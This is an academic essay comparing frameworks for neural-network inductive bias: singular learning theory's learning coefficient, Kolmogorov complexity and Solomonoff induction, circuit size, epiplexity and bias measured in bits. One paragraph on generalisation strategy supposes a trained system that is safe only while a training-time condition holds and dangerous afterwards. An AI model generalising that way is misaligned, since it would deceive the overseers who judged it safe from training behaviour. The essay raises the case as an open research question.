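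The formula assumes that the examples are independent draws from one source, the weights stay within fixed limits, the prior is positive near the solution, and no nearby solution with the same loss has a lower λ. It also assumes that the loss is analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around every point. ReLU networks violate this last assumption because of their kinks.

A further condition, called relatively finite variance, requires all the weights with the lowest expected loss to make the same predictions on data from the source. It also limits how much the loss can vary between examples. Both requirements hold if some weights reproduce the source exactly. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear whether they hold for real data.

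### Estimating λ in a trained network

Researchers know the exact λ for only a few kinds of network. For the rest, Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises:

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*)], with β = 1/ln n.

The average is over weights near w*, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−nβLₙ(w)). It is exactly 1/(2nβ) for the loss w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4. With 10,000 examples, the average loss is about 0.00046 for w² and 0.00023 for w⁴.

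In a large network, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples the weights. It takes gradient steps on random batches, adds random noise to each step and pulls the weights back towards w*. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains how to choose the strength of the pull. The samples must cover the region around the solution without entering neighbouring regions. Lau and colleagues conjecture that a suitable pull leaves the estimate of λ correct.

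Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had derived exact values. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimate (λ̂) and higher test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached zero training loss. No exact values are known for ResNets, so they compare only networks that differ in one setting.

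The ResNet result resembles the early evidence for flatness. Apart from a scaling factor, the estimator λ̂ is a PAC-Bayes flatness measure with an unusual choice of distribution, so it may be as unreliable as other flatness measures. Lau and colleagues tested λ̂ across fewer combinations of settings than Jiang and colleagues used to test earlier measures.

Estimates of λ for language models are far below half the number of parameters. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reports a λ̂ of 32 for a model with a million parameters, 76.1 for one with 15 million and 39.3 for one with 33 million. If the last figure is accurate, halving the permitted error would take about 39 more bits, compared with 16.5 million for a regular model of the same size. Near the trained weights, these networks are much more compressible than their size suggests. However, the estimates depend on the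 sampling settings, and these models are tiny by current standards.

### Stages in the training of transformers

If λ̂ reflects the structure of a solution, it should change when a network learns something new. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000, learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt gave input-output pairs from a new linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output.

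The researchers estimated λ throughout training, smoothed the resulting curve and treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages. They then examined what each model had learned at each stage. The language model's training had five stages, and the table shows the first four.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which token tends to follow another | The best answer that ignores the examples in the prompt |
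| 2 | Common longer phrases | How to infer the rule from the prompt |
| 3 | Attention heads that look at the previous token | Specialisation to the kinds of prompt in the training data |
| 4 | Induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it | Further specialisation |

Training runs with other random seeds produced similar stages. In the regression model, measures of curvature did not reveal the same boundaries, which is evidence that λ̂ reflects something that curvature does not.

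The link to the free-energy formula is looser. The formula describes a Bayesian learner that switches solutions as the number of examples grows, whereas Hoogland and colleagues followed a single network through gradient descent. They call the connection an analogy. λ̂ also fell during some stages while the model improved. The formula's two main terms do not predict this, because a Bayesian learner would have preferred a solution with both lower loss and lower λ from the start. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that smaller terms may also matter. They also found the plateaus first and then searched for changes that coincided with them, which is a weaker test than predicting the changes in advance.

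### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

To apply the free-energy formula to ordinary training, researchers need to know when gradient descent and Bayesian inference should agree. In the sampling experiments, the two often agreed, but not always.

The argument that random batches make training sample from the posterior assumes that the noise from those batches is roughly constant and equally strong in all directions. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), training must also use small steps and batches much smaller than the training set, and the weights then follow a tempered posterior in the long run. In a tempered posterior, the probability of the data is raised to some power in Bayes' rule, which strengthens or weakens the data's influence.

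*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) shows how noise of this kind could draw training towards solutions with a low λ. In one case of its main example, the loss is x₁⁴x₂², which is zero on both axes. Near a point on the x₁-axis other than the origin, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the axis, so λ is 1/2. Near such a point on the x₂-axis, it grows with the fourth power, so λ is 1/4. In the limit of small learning rates, a point on the x₁-axis drifts towards the origin at the rate 2/x₁, speeding up as it approaches. It then moves onto the x₂-axis and stays there. Because the loss is zero along the whole route, differences in loss cannot explain why the point ends up on the x₂-axis.

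For general analytic losses, Larsson derives a candidate for this limiting motion but does not prove that training converges to it. The candidate assumes equal noise in all directions, but the noise from random batches varies by direction. It also uses the loss on one fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory uses the expected loss and lets the number of examples grow.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker do not assume that the weights wander like ordinary Brownian motion, in which the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. They observed slower movement late in training and modelled it as diffusion through a porous material, with

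distance ∝ t^(d/2λ).

Here d, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly training spreads through the weights it can reach. The paper concludes that within a region where λ is roughly constant, gradient descent settles into a tempered posterior, adjusted for how accessible different weights are.

This result requires large batches, a small learning rate and weights close to a point where the gradient vanishes. It does not cover Adam. It also requires the weights to settle into a steady distribution, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker qualify with "if it exists" in the abstract of the 2026 conference version.

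The evidence for the match with the posterior comes from many small networks trained on "moons", an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents. The tempered posterior and the observed distribution over groups of solutions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But the researchers chose one setting of the theory by comparing its predictions with that observed distribution. They also report that the diffusion equation closely fits larger language and image models. That result is less informative about λ, because they calculate d from the same curve that the equation has to fit, so a different λ would fit equally well with a different d.

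### Skalse's objection

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) argues that solutions with a low λ need not generalise well, even if gradient descent prefers them. Skalse, a co-author of *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, accepts that gradient descent resembles Bayesian inference. His criticism concerns the parameter–function map, which, together with the prior over weights, determines which functions a Bayesian learner favours. The free-energy formula holds for almost any prior and any map that satisfies its conditions, including maps that favour functions that generalise poorly. It therefore cannot explain by itself why neural networks favour functions that generalise well.

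Skalse illustrates the objection with a polynomial that has 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both pass through the point (1, 1). He argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because many settings of the weights produce it, and that this learner would therefore prefer the more complicated function.

The example appears to be wrong. If the inputs vary enough to determine the polynomial, the learner must get five coefficients right, and each adds 1/2 to λ, so λ is 5/2 whether the true function is 1 or x⁴. The constant has the higher multiplicity, 11 compared with 7 for x⁴, which favours it when λ is equal.

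The objection itself survives, and Lau and colleagues constructed a better example in response to it. Their model has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes

f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ is a table of random values. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for f₁ and 1/16 for f₂. If one draws w uniformly at random, f₂ makes up at least 99 per cent of the mixture with a probability of 56 per cent. For f₁, the probability is 0.13 per cent. A low λ therefore does not imply a short description. It means that the function is easy for this particular model to express, and a model with a different map could have the opposite bias.

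### What defenders of the theory reply

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who co-wrote Lau and colleagues' paper, answered Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this if its assumptions hold in practice. The second is why neural networks generalise well when many other models of the same size would not. He agrees that the theory is far from answering the second question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism of the theory.

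Murfet argues that the theory still makes the second question more precise. For weights drawn from the posterior, Watanabe's results give an expected loss on new data of approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution itself and ν is a second coefficient, the singular fluctuation. If λ + ν were 100, for example, 50,000 examples would bring the expected loss within 0.002 of L₀. Researchers would then have to explain why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepts that this reduction is not trivial, but he thinks that studying the parameter–function map directly is more promising.

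Other replies suggested why low λ and simplicity might coincide in neural networks in particular. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data, and the learner has four. The fourth unit can have an output weight of zero, which leaves its other weights free to take any value. If the units are tanh units with one input and a bias term, the unused unit adds at most 1/2 to λ, while a unit the function needs can add 3/2. Functions that need fewer units therefore tend to have a lower λ.

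ReLU networks have a similar property. When two neighbouring straight pieces of a function line up, the kink between them disappears, and the parameters that set its position can change without changing the function. Functions with fewer visible kinks leave more freedom to change the parameters in this way.

These arguments connect λ to a specific kind of simplicity, measured by the number of units or kinks a function needs. Skalse agrees that low λ almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks. But this correlation depends on their parameter–function map and does not follow from the general theorems. It also explains good generalisation only if small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. One commenter made a similar criticism of Skalse's own account, arguing that a general tendency of simple maps to favour simple functions does not explain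 why neural networks do better than polynomials.

Skalse also objects to the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees generalisation for any class of functions with a finite VC dimension. Murfet replies that only experiments can show how much data the formula needs. The formula worked surprisingly well with few examples in the small network that compresses six numbers, but he considers its usefulness for large language models an open question. Both expect the theory to be more useful for explaining sudden changes during training than for explaining generalisation.

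### The learning coefficient and the four tests

The learning coefficient λ has an exact definition, and unlike norms and sharpness, rescaling the weights does not change it. But it is hard to measure accurately enough. If two solutions have the same loss on 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes the solution with the lower λ about 50,000 times as probable, up to constants, so an error of that size in an estimate would matter a great deal. Researchers can check estimates against exact values in very few kinds of network.

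The free-energy formula applies to any architecture that meets its conditions. These exclude ReLU networks, but that may not matter much in practice because smooth functions can approximate ReLU units. A more serious gap is that the formula does not account for the optimiser. Adam and stochastic gradient descent can learn different functions from the same data. Researchers can estimate λ for both results after training, but they cannot use the formula to predict which optimiser will produce which result.

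For a Bayesian learner, theorems connect λ to the expected loss on data from the same source. They may also have implications for generalisation strategy, because the condition of relatively finite variance requires the best solutions to agree on data from that source but not on other inputs. If a shape rule and a texture rule classified all ordinary photographs identically, they would have the same loss, and a Bayesian learner with enough data would favour the rule with the lower λ. To predict which rule a network would learn, researchers would have to find weights that implement each rule and estimate λ for both.

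## Description length as a candidate framework

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function in a fixed code. Unlike the learning coefficient, which measures how easily one particular model expresses a function, it need not refer to any model. The tightest generalisation bounds are already based on description length, and they give a strong guarantee for a network that compresses to a short file. Some researchers also propose that neural networks favour functions with short descriptions, and that this bias is close to the best any learner could have.

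### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, written K, is the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that prints the string. In Python, the expression `"01"*10**6` repeats 01 a million times. At eight bits per character, it takes 80 bits to produce a string of two million bits. The string 0101010101 has the same pattern, but `"01"*5` takes 48 bits to produce only ten, so it saves nothing.

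Most strings have no short program, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. At most about one string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string.

Switching to another language changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that runs one language inside the other. If the interpreter is 100,000 bits long, the choice of language hardly affects K for a string whose shortest program has a billion bits, but it can be the largest influence on K for a table of 128 yes-or-no answers.

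Nobody can calculate K in general, because some programs run forever and no method can identify all of them. A short program proves that K is small, but no general method can prove that K is larger than a certain size.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on program length, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. A universal computer can run any program. The prior weight M(x) of a string x is the probability that such a computer's output begins with x when it reads coin flips as its program. The flips produce any given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs have high weight.

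Suppose the data so far consist of 01 repeated 1,037,412 times. A very short program repeats 01 forever. A program that breaks the pattern at this point also has to contain the number 1,037,412, which takes about 20 more bits. The prior therefore gives this program a weight lower by a factor of about 2²⁰, or a million, and strongly favours another 01.

Prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction. Its main guarantee is about log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits for each symbol that occurs, where p is the probability the predictor gave that symbol. Suppose another predictor has a program of ℓ bits and gives the whole sequence x the probability ν(x). Then M(x) is at least about 2^(−ℓ)ν(x), because the coin flips produce that program with probability 2^(−ℓ). Taking logarithms shows that the total loss of Solomonoff induction is at most about ℓ bits above the other predictor's. If the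 program is 1,000 bits long and the sequence has a million symbols, the excess averages at most about 0.001 bits per symbol.

No computer can carry out this method exactly, and no computable method can match its guarantee. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg gives a simple version of a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol. A second predictor that runs the same construction is also computable and predicts the whole sequence perfectly.

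### The bound for random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues explained their sampling results with a bound on the probability P(f) that a random network computes the function f:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

The bound follows from a way of describing f. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of random weights can, in principle, calculate the probability of every function. They can then give each function a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so that common functions have short ones. The most common function in the seven-input experiment, which came up about once in 89 draws, would have a code word of about 6.5 bits. A description of the architecture and the weight distribution, followed by the code word, is enough to reconstruct f. If the description takes b bits, then

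K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + b,

and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1.

This upper limit prevents complex functions from being common, but simple functions can still be rare. Parity, for example, has a very short program, but random networks may almost never compute it.

For small functions, the exact bound is also useless in any ordinary programming language. A function of seven inputs is a table of 128 bits, so K(f) can hardly exceed 128. A Python description of the network would take far more than 128 bits, which is only 16 characters. This makes b so large that the right-hand side is above 1 for every function.

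In practice, researchers replace K with the Lempel–Ziv complexity of the function's output table and estimate a and b for the network. This makes the bound usable, but it is no longer a theorem. Lempel–Ziv complexity captures repeated patterns but misses most other regularities. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but their Lempel–Ziv complexity is about as high as that of a random string. A network that often produced these digits would violate the Lempel–Ziv version of the bound even if it satisfied the exact one.

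No theorem guaranteed the close fit in the experiments, so it is a real finding about networks, but it is weaker evidence that they share Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg finds it interesting that a network's prior resembles the distribution implied by a popular compression algorithm, but doubts that it helps to call this an approximation of a universal prior. He argues that researchers still have to find out which kinds of data this bias suits.

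### Simple data and simple networks

A bias toward short descriptions is useful only if real data can be described briefly. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) examined whether data have short descriptions and whether networks are biased toward them.

For the data, they used trained networks to compress labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability of p, that label can be stored in about log₂(1/p) bits. Decoding also requires the network, so the network's compressed size counts towards the total. Without a network, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels take log₂10 bits each, or about 166,000 bits in total. Convolutional networks reduced the total well below this, even with the network and the decoding software included. Simple fully connected networks did the same for most of a collection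 of tabular data sets. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so the researchers could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the networks' bias was specific to images by giving convolutional networks tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, with each column treated as a pixel. The arrangement of these pixels has no meaning, so a bias towards visual patterns should not help. Generalisation bounds based on the networks' compressed size still accounted for most of their accuracy.

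The third test used sequences of numbers. The researchers defined a small language of arithmetic expressions in which they could measure a sequence's complexity directly. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, generated simple sequences with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and this bias was stronger in its larger versions. GPT models with random weights were also more likely to generate simple sequences.

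The random models are the best evidence that the architecture contributes, because GPT-3 could have learned its bias toward simplicity from text. The results for labels are less surprising, because people usually publish a data set expecting its labels to be predictable, and predictable labels can be compressed. The experiments also used different codes for labels and sequences. Measures of simplicity often disagree, so these results do not show that the data are simple in the same sense that the networks are biased toward simplicity.

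### Information vantage points

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept that both data and networks favour low complexity, but ask what the complexity is relative to. They also object that the past success of simple explanations is itself past data, so the no-free-lunch argument applies to it too. They instead propose favouring accessible predictors, meaning ones the learner could find with a short program that uses everything it already has.

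Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate accessibility with ways to specify the text of *Hamlet*. One can write out the play, send a compressed file, give a command that downloads it, or write "Text of Hamlet" to someone who knows where to find a copy. Each description is shorter than the one before but requires the recipient to already have more. They use the term *information vantage point* for everything the recipient has. Formally, it is a universal computer with access to an oracle q, a store of background information that might include the whole web. The prior M^q is Solomonoff's prior for programs that can consult q.

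The theorem, which they published in September 2026, compares M^q with any rival predictor p on any sequence x. Up to a constant,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ log₂ [ M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ].

M^(p,q) is the same prior with the rival's code added to the oracle. The right-hand side is the number of bits that access to this code would save in predicting x, so it measures the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. The theorem holds because a predictor with access to the rival's code can run it. M^(p,q) therefore predicts at least about as well as the rival, so the rival's advantage over M^q is at most about that of M^(p,q).

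Suppose x records 1,000 coin flips. A rival whose code contains the results has zero loss, while M^q has a loss of about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows this gap because the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of information about x. Suppose another rival's code contains a million random bits that it uses to set a network's starting weights. The older guarantee, based on program length, would allow this rival an advantage of a million bits, but the new one allows almost none because the random bits contain no information about the coin flips.

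Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program cannot reliably create such information. If an engineer's method adds r bits of new code to the vantage point, its predictors have on average at most about r bits of extra information about the data. Doing much better than M^q requires either more information or a lot of luck.

This gives a reason to prefer the line to the cubic on the 0-to-18 problem. A short program can choose f(x) = x after seeing only f(4) = 4. A program that chose the cubic predicting f(0) = 9 before seeing all three observations would need equivalent information written into it. The theorem guarantees only that no realistic alternative would predict much better over the whole sequence, so f(0) might still not be 0.

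### What the theorem leaves open

Unlike generalisation bounds, the theorem does not assume i.i.d. data, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the data. However, it limits only the total excess loss. A predictor that gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million loses about 20 bits, so a limit of 100 bits allows five such mistakes, even at the worst possible moments.

The theorem also holds only for log loss, which lets an uncertain predictor spread probability over the possible outcomes. If the loss is instead the number of wrong yes-or-no answers, some sequences make M^q wrong every time, while a predictor that always gives the same answer is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that these sequences would not arise naturally, and they leave a general bound to future work.

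Their example from AI safety illustrates an open question about generalisation strategy. Suppose a condition holds throughout training but not once the system is in use. Safe training responses then fit both "be safe" and "be safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise". The second rule seems more complicated, but its extra length may be small, and both rules have the same log loss on the training data.

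### Whether networks approximate the ideal

Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence that AI systems approximate M^q as preliminary. Part of the evidence they cite is a 2024 proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide networks, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up disproportionately large regions of weight space. A random search for weights that fit the data is therefore likely to find one of these functions. Narrow networks can directly encode small logic circuits, which connects them to simple computations.

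But a short program may need a large circuit, because a program can repeat a few instructions many times. Transformers can repeat computations by writing out intermediate steps, but researchers have not shown that the weight space of transformers favours all short programs. It is also unclear how far such a preference would survive practical training.

Other evidence comes from learning within a prompt, which several researchers have compared to Bayesian inference. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs with a time limit, so that the networks would learn to imitate Solomonoff induction. This shows that a network can learn to approximate the method on such data, but it cannot explain how the network generalises to unseen sequences, since many functions fit any finite training set. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the bias in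 algorithms and architectures before any training.

### Sterkenburg's critique

A further difficulty is that almost any prediction method can count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, one can choose a universal computer and a time limit under which the method approximates it. The computer only has to run that method's program before the time limit allows any others. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the computer.

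The choice of computer changes K by at most a constant, which is the usual reply to this objection, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. For a given sequence, switching computers can therefore change the ratio between two prior weights by any amount. The invariance theorem, which establishes the bound, does not ensure that versions of Solomonoff induction based on different computers make the same predictions, even for very long sequences.

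The vantage point partly resolves this objection. If people have access to several computers, Ebtekar and colleagues put interpreters for all of them into the oracle, so that switching from one to another takes only a short instruction. This removes the arbitrary choice when the learner's information is known. For an untrained network, someone still has to decide what the oracle contains. They suggest common computing operations, but this suggestion is not specific enough to calculate a prior.

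Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity explains Solomonoff induction's success. Many other random sources could replace the fair coin flips and produce the same family of priors, but program length would then no longer determine the weights. The guarantee comes from giving every rival some weight, regardless of which rivals count as simple. No computable approximation keeps the guarantee against every computable rival, so in his view the practical advice is little more than to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

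He is right that the ideal cannot explain generalisation in real networks by itself. The theorem about vantage points can still separate two reasons for a mistake, whether or not networks approximate the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify water birds by the water behind them. If M^q would make the same mistake, the remedy is more information; otherwise, a better algorithm might help. But nobody can calculate M^q to find out which is the case.

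### Circuits instead of programs

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. For example, a program that prints the billionth digit of π is short but slow, and a network has a limited number of operations for each prediction. Circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute a function, accounts for this limit. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, argues that training ResNets approximately minimises circuit size.

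No known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits given data is much better than trying every circuit. Jacot shows that the problem is closer to convex for functions that are hard to approximate. Suppose that approximating a function to within an error of ε takes about ε^(−γ) gates. With γ = 3, halving the error takes eight times as many gates. When γ is above 2, the average of many such functions is as easy to compute as the functions themselves, up to a constant factor. The set of functions that circuits of a given size can approximate is then nearly convex, and in a convex problem gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

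The threshold is 2 because estimating an average by random sampling to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples. When the functions are harder to compute than that, most of the samples can be rough approximations that take little computation, so sampling adds little to the total. Jacot places language models far above the threshold. Their error falls slowly with more data, roughly as N^(−0.095), which corresponds to a γ of about 19 under his formula for squared error. Language models use log loss, so the comparison is rough.

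Circuits consist of separate gates, which gradient descent cannot adjust gradually. Jacot therefore relates circuits to a measure of a ResNet's weights. The simplest form of this measure multiplies each weight's size by how strongly the output responds to that weight, then adds up the results. If the total is R, one can argue heuristically that all but about R²/ε² connections can be removed while changing the output by only about ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections remain, however large the network was.

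The theorem uses a more complicated version of this measure. It shows that functions with a low value have small circuits, and that sufficiently smooth functions with small circuits have a low value. The match is loose, because minimising the measure only guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size. If 1,000 gates would be enough, the result could have a million. The measure also favours functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, which is a different kind of simplicity from having a small circuit.

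No one yet knows whether training minimises the measure. Jacot aims to prove in future work that gradient descent finds an approximately smallest circuit, but the proof may require a different version of the measure. The present results show that ResNets would favour small circuits if training kept the measure low.

### What a limited learner can extract from data

Limits on computation also change how much there is to learn from a data set. A pseudorandom number generator can turn a short seed into a billion bits that look like coin flips. The output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program and the seed reproduce it. But a learner with limited time cannot find the pattern, so for that learner the bits are noise.

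*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It excludes whatever such a learner cannot predict, including the output of pseudorandom generators and chaotic systems. In standard information theory, a fixed transformation of the data cannot add information, and the order of the data does not affect how much information they contain. But transforming or reordering the data can allow a limited learner to extract more structure from them.

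The researchers report practical ways to estimate epiplexity. The estimates differ between data sources, track performance on later tasks, and helped to identify changes to data sets that improve generalisation to unfamiliar data. Epiplexity describes the data but doesn't predict which of the several functions that fit the data a network will learn. It could still supply part of what a theory of inductive bias lacks, since researchers have few measures of the structure in natural data.

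### Inductive bias in bits

Another approach measures how much bias a task requires. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, start with a broad space of functions and a probability distribution over it, usually restricted to functions that fit the training data. The bias needed to reach a test error of ε is

I = −log₂ P(test error ≤ ε).

If one function in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires ten bits. On the 0-to-18 problem, 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, so picking out the line takes about 68 bits. If we consider only polynomials up to the cubic, 19 fit, and picking out the line takes about 4.2 bits. If we consider only straight lines, just one fits, so no bits are needed. The number of bits therefore depends on the set of functions we start with as well as on the task.

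For real tasks, good functions are usually too rare to find by sampling, so Boopathy and colleagues estimated their probability by extrapolation. They sampled functions, measured their squared errors on test data and fitted a scaled non-central chi-squared distribution to those errors. This distribution has three adjustable parameters and a theoretical motivation for models that are linear in their weights. They then used the fitted curve to estimate the probability of errors much lower than any they had observed.

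The experiments used two starting spaces. The first came from kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, which treats nearby inputs as similar, and 100,000 functions were drawn from it. The second consisted of fully connected ReLU networks with nine layers of 512 units, 100 of which were trained from different starting weights and with different orders of the training examples.

| Task | Bits needed, kernel space | Bits needed, network space |
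|---|---|---|
| Controlling an inverted pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST digits | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (matching a handwritten character to one of five examples) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that choosing a neural network supplies a lot of bias. On MNIST, it reduces the bias still needed by about 2,500 bits. It helps much less on Omniglot, where an ordinary network has no built-in tendency to compare the new character with the five examples.

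They also scored published models by the number of bits needed to match their test errors, again starting from the space of fully connected networks. On a set of house-number photographs, AlexNet scored 67.5 bits and DenseNet, a later convolutional network, scored 507.1 bits. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet scored 0 bits and DenseNet scored 7.2 bits.

The exact figures deserve little confidence. A sample of 100 networks can directly measure probabilities only down to about one in 100, or 6.6 bits. The CIFAR-10 figure of 327.3 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in 10⁹⁸, so it depends almost entirely on the shape of the fitted curve far from the data. To score published models, the researchers also had to convert accuracies into squared errors, which they did by simply subtracting each accuracy from 1. This conversion may explain AlexNet's score of 0 on CIFAR-10, which implies that fully connected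 networks typically do at least as well.

Even an exact value would measure only the amount of bias. Two classifiers with the same test error have the same score, even if one relies on shape and the other on texture.

### How the measures meet the four tests

The table compares three of these quantities on most of the requirements for a theory of inductive bias.

| Quantity | What researchers must fix first | What they can measure | What theorems connect it to |
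|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | A universal computer | Upper limits, from compressed files | Error on data from the same source, and total log loss on any sequence |
| Circuit size | The permitted error and types of gate | Approximate upper limits, from a network's weights | Error on data from the same source |
| Bias in bits | A space of functions and a distribution over it | Estimates extrapolated from samples | No outcome beyond the test error that defines it |

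The remaining requirement is that the framework be valid across architectures and optimisers. Kolmogorov complexity and circuit size meet it because they do not depend on how a network came to compute a function. They therefore cannot explain why Adam and stochastic gradient descent learn different functions from the same data. The measure in bits can include the optimiser if the functions are sampled by training networks, but each new optimiser then requires a new sample.

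The parity function has a short program and a small circuit, but gradient descent would probably take very long to learn it when its inputs are hidden among many others. Program length and circuit size measure how much code or computation a function needs, but not how hard it is to find by small changes to the weights. No one has yet proved when training finds a function whose description is close to the shortest.

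Predicting a network's generalisation strategy would also require much more precise measurements. Under a prior based on program length, a shape rule that is ten bits shorter than a texture rule gets about a thousand times as much weight. Compressed image classifiers take up thousands of bits, and their file sizes are only upper bounds on the length of the shortest description. A ten-bit difference between two files would therefore not show which rule is simpler.
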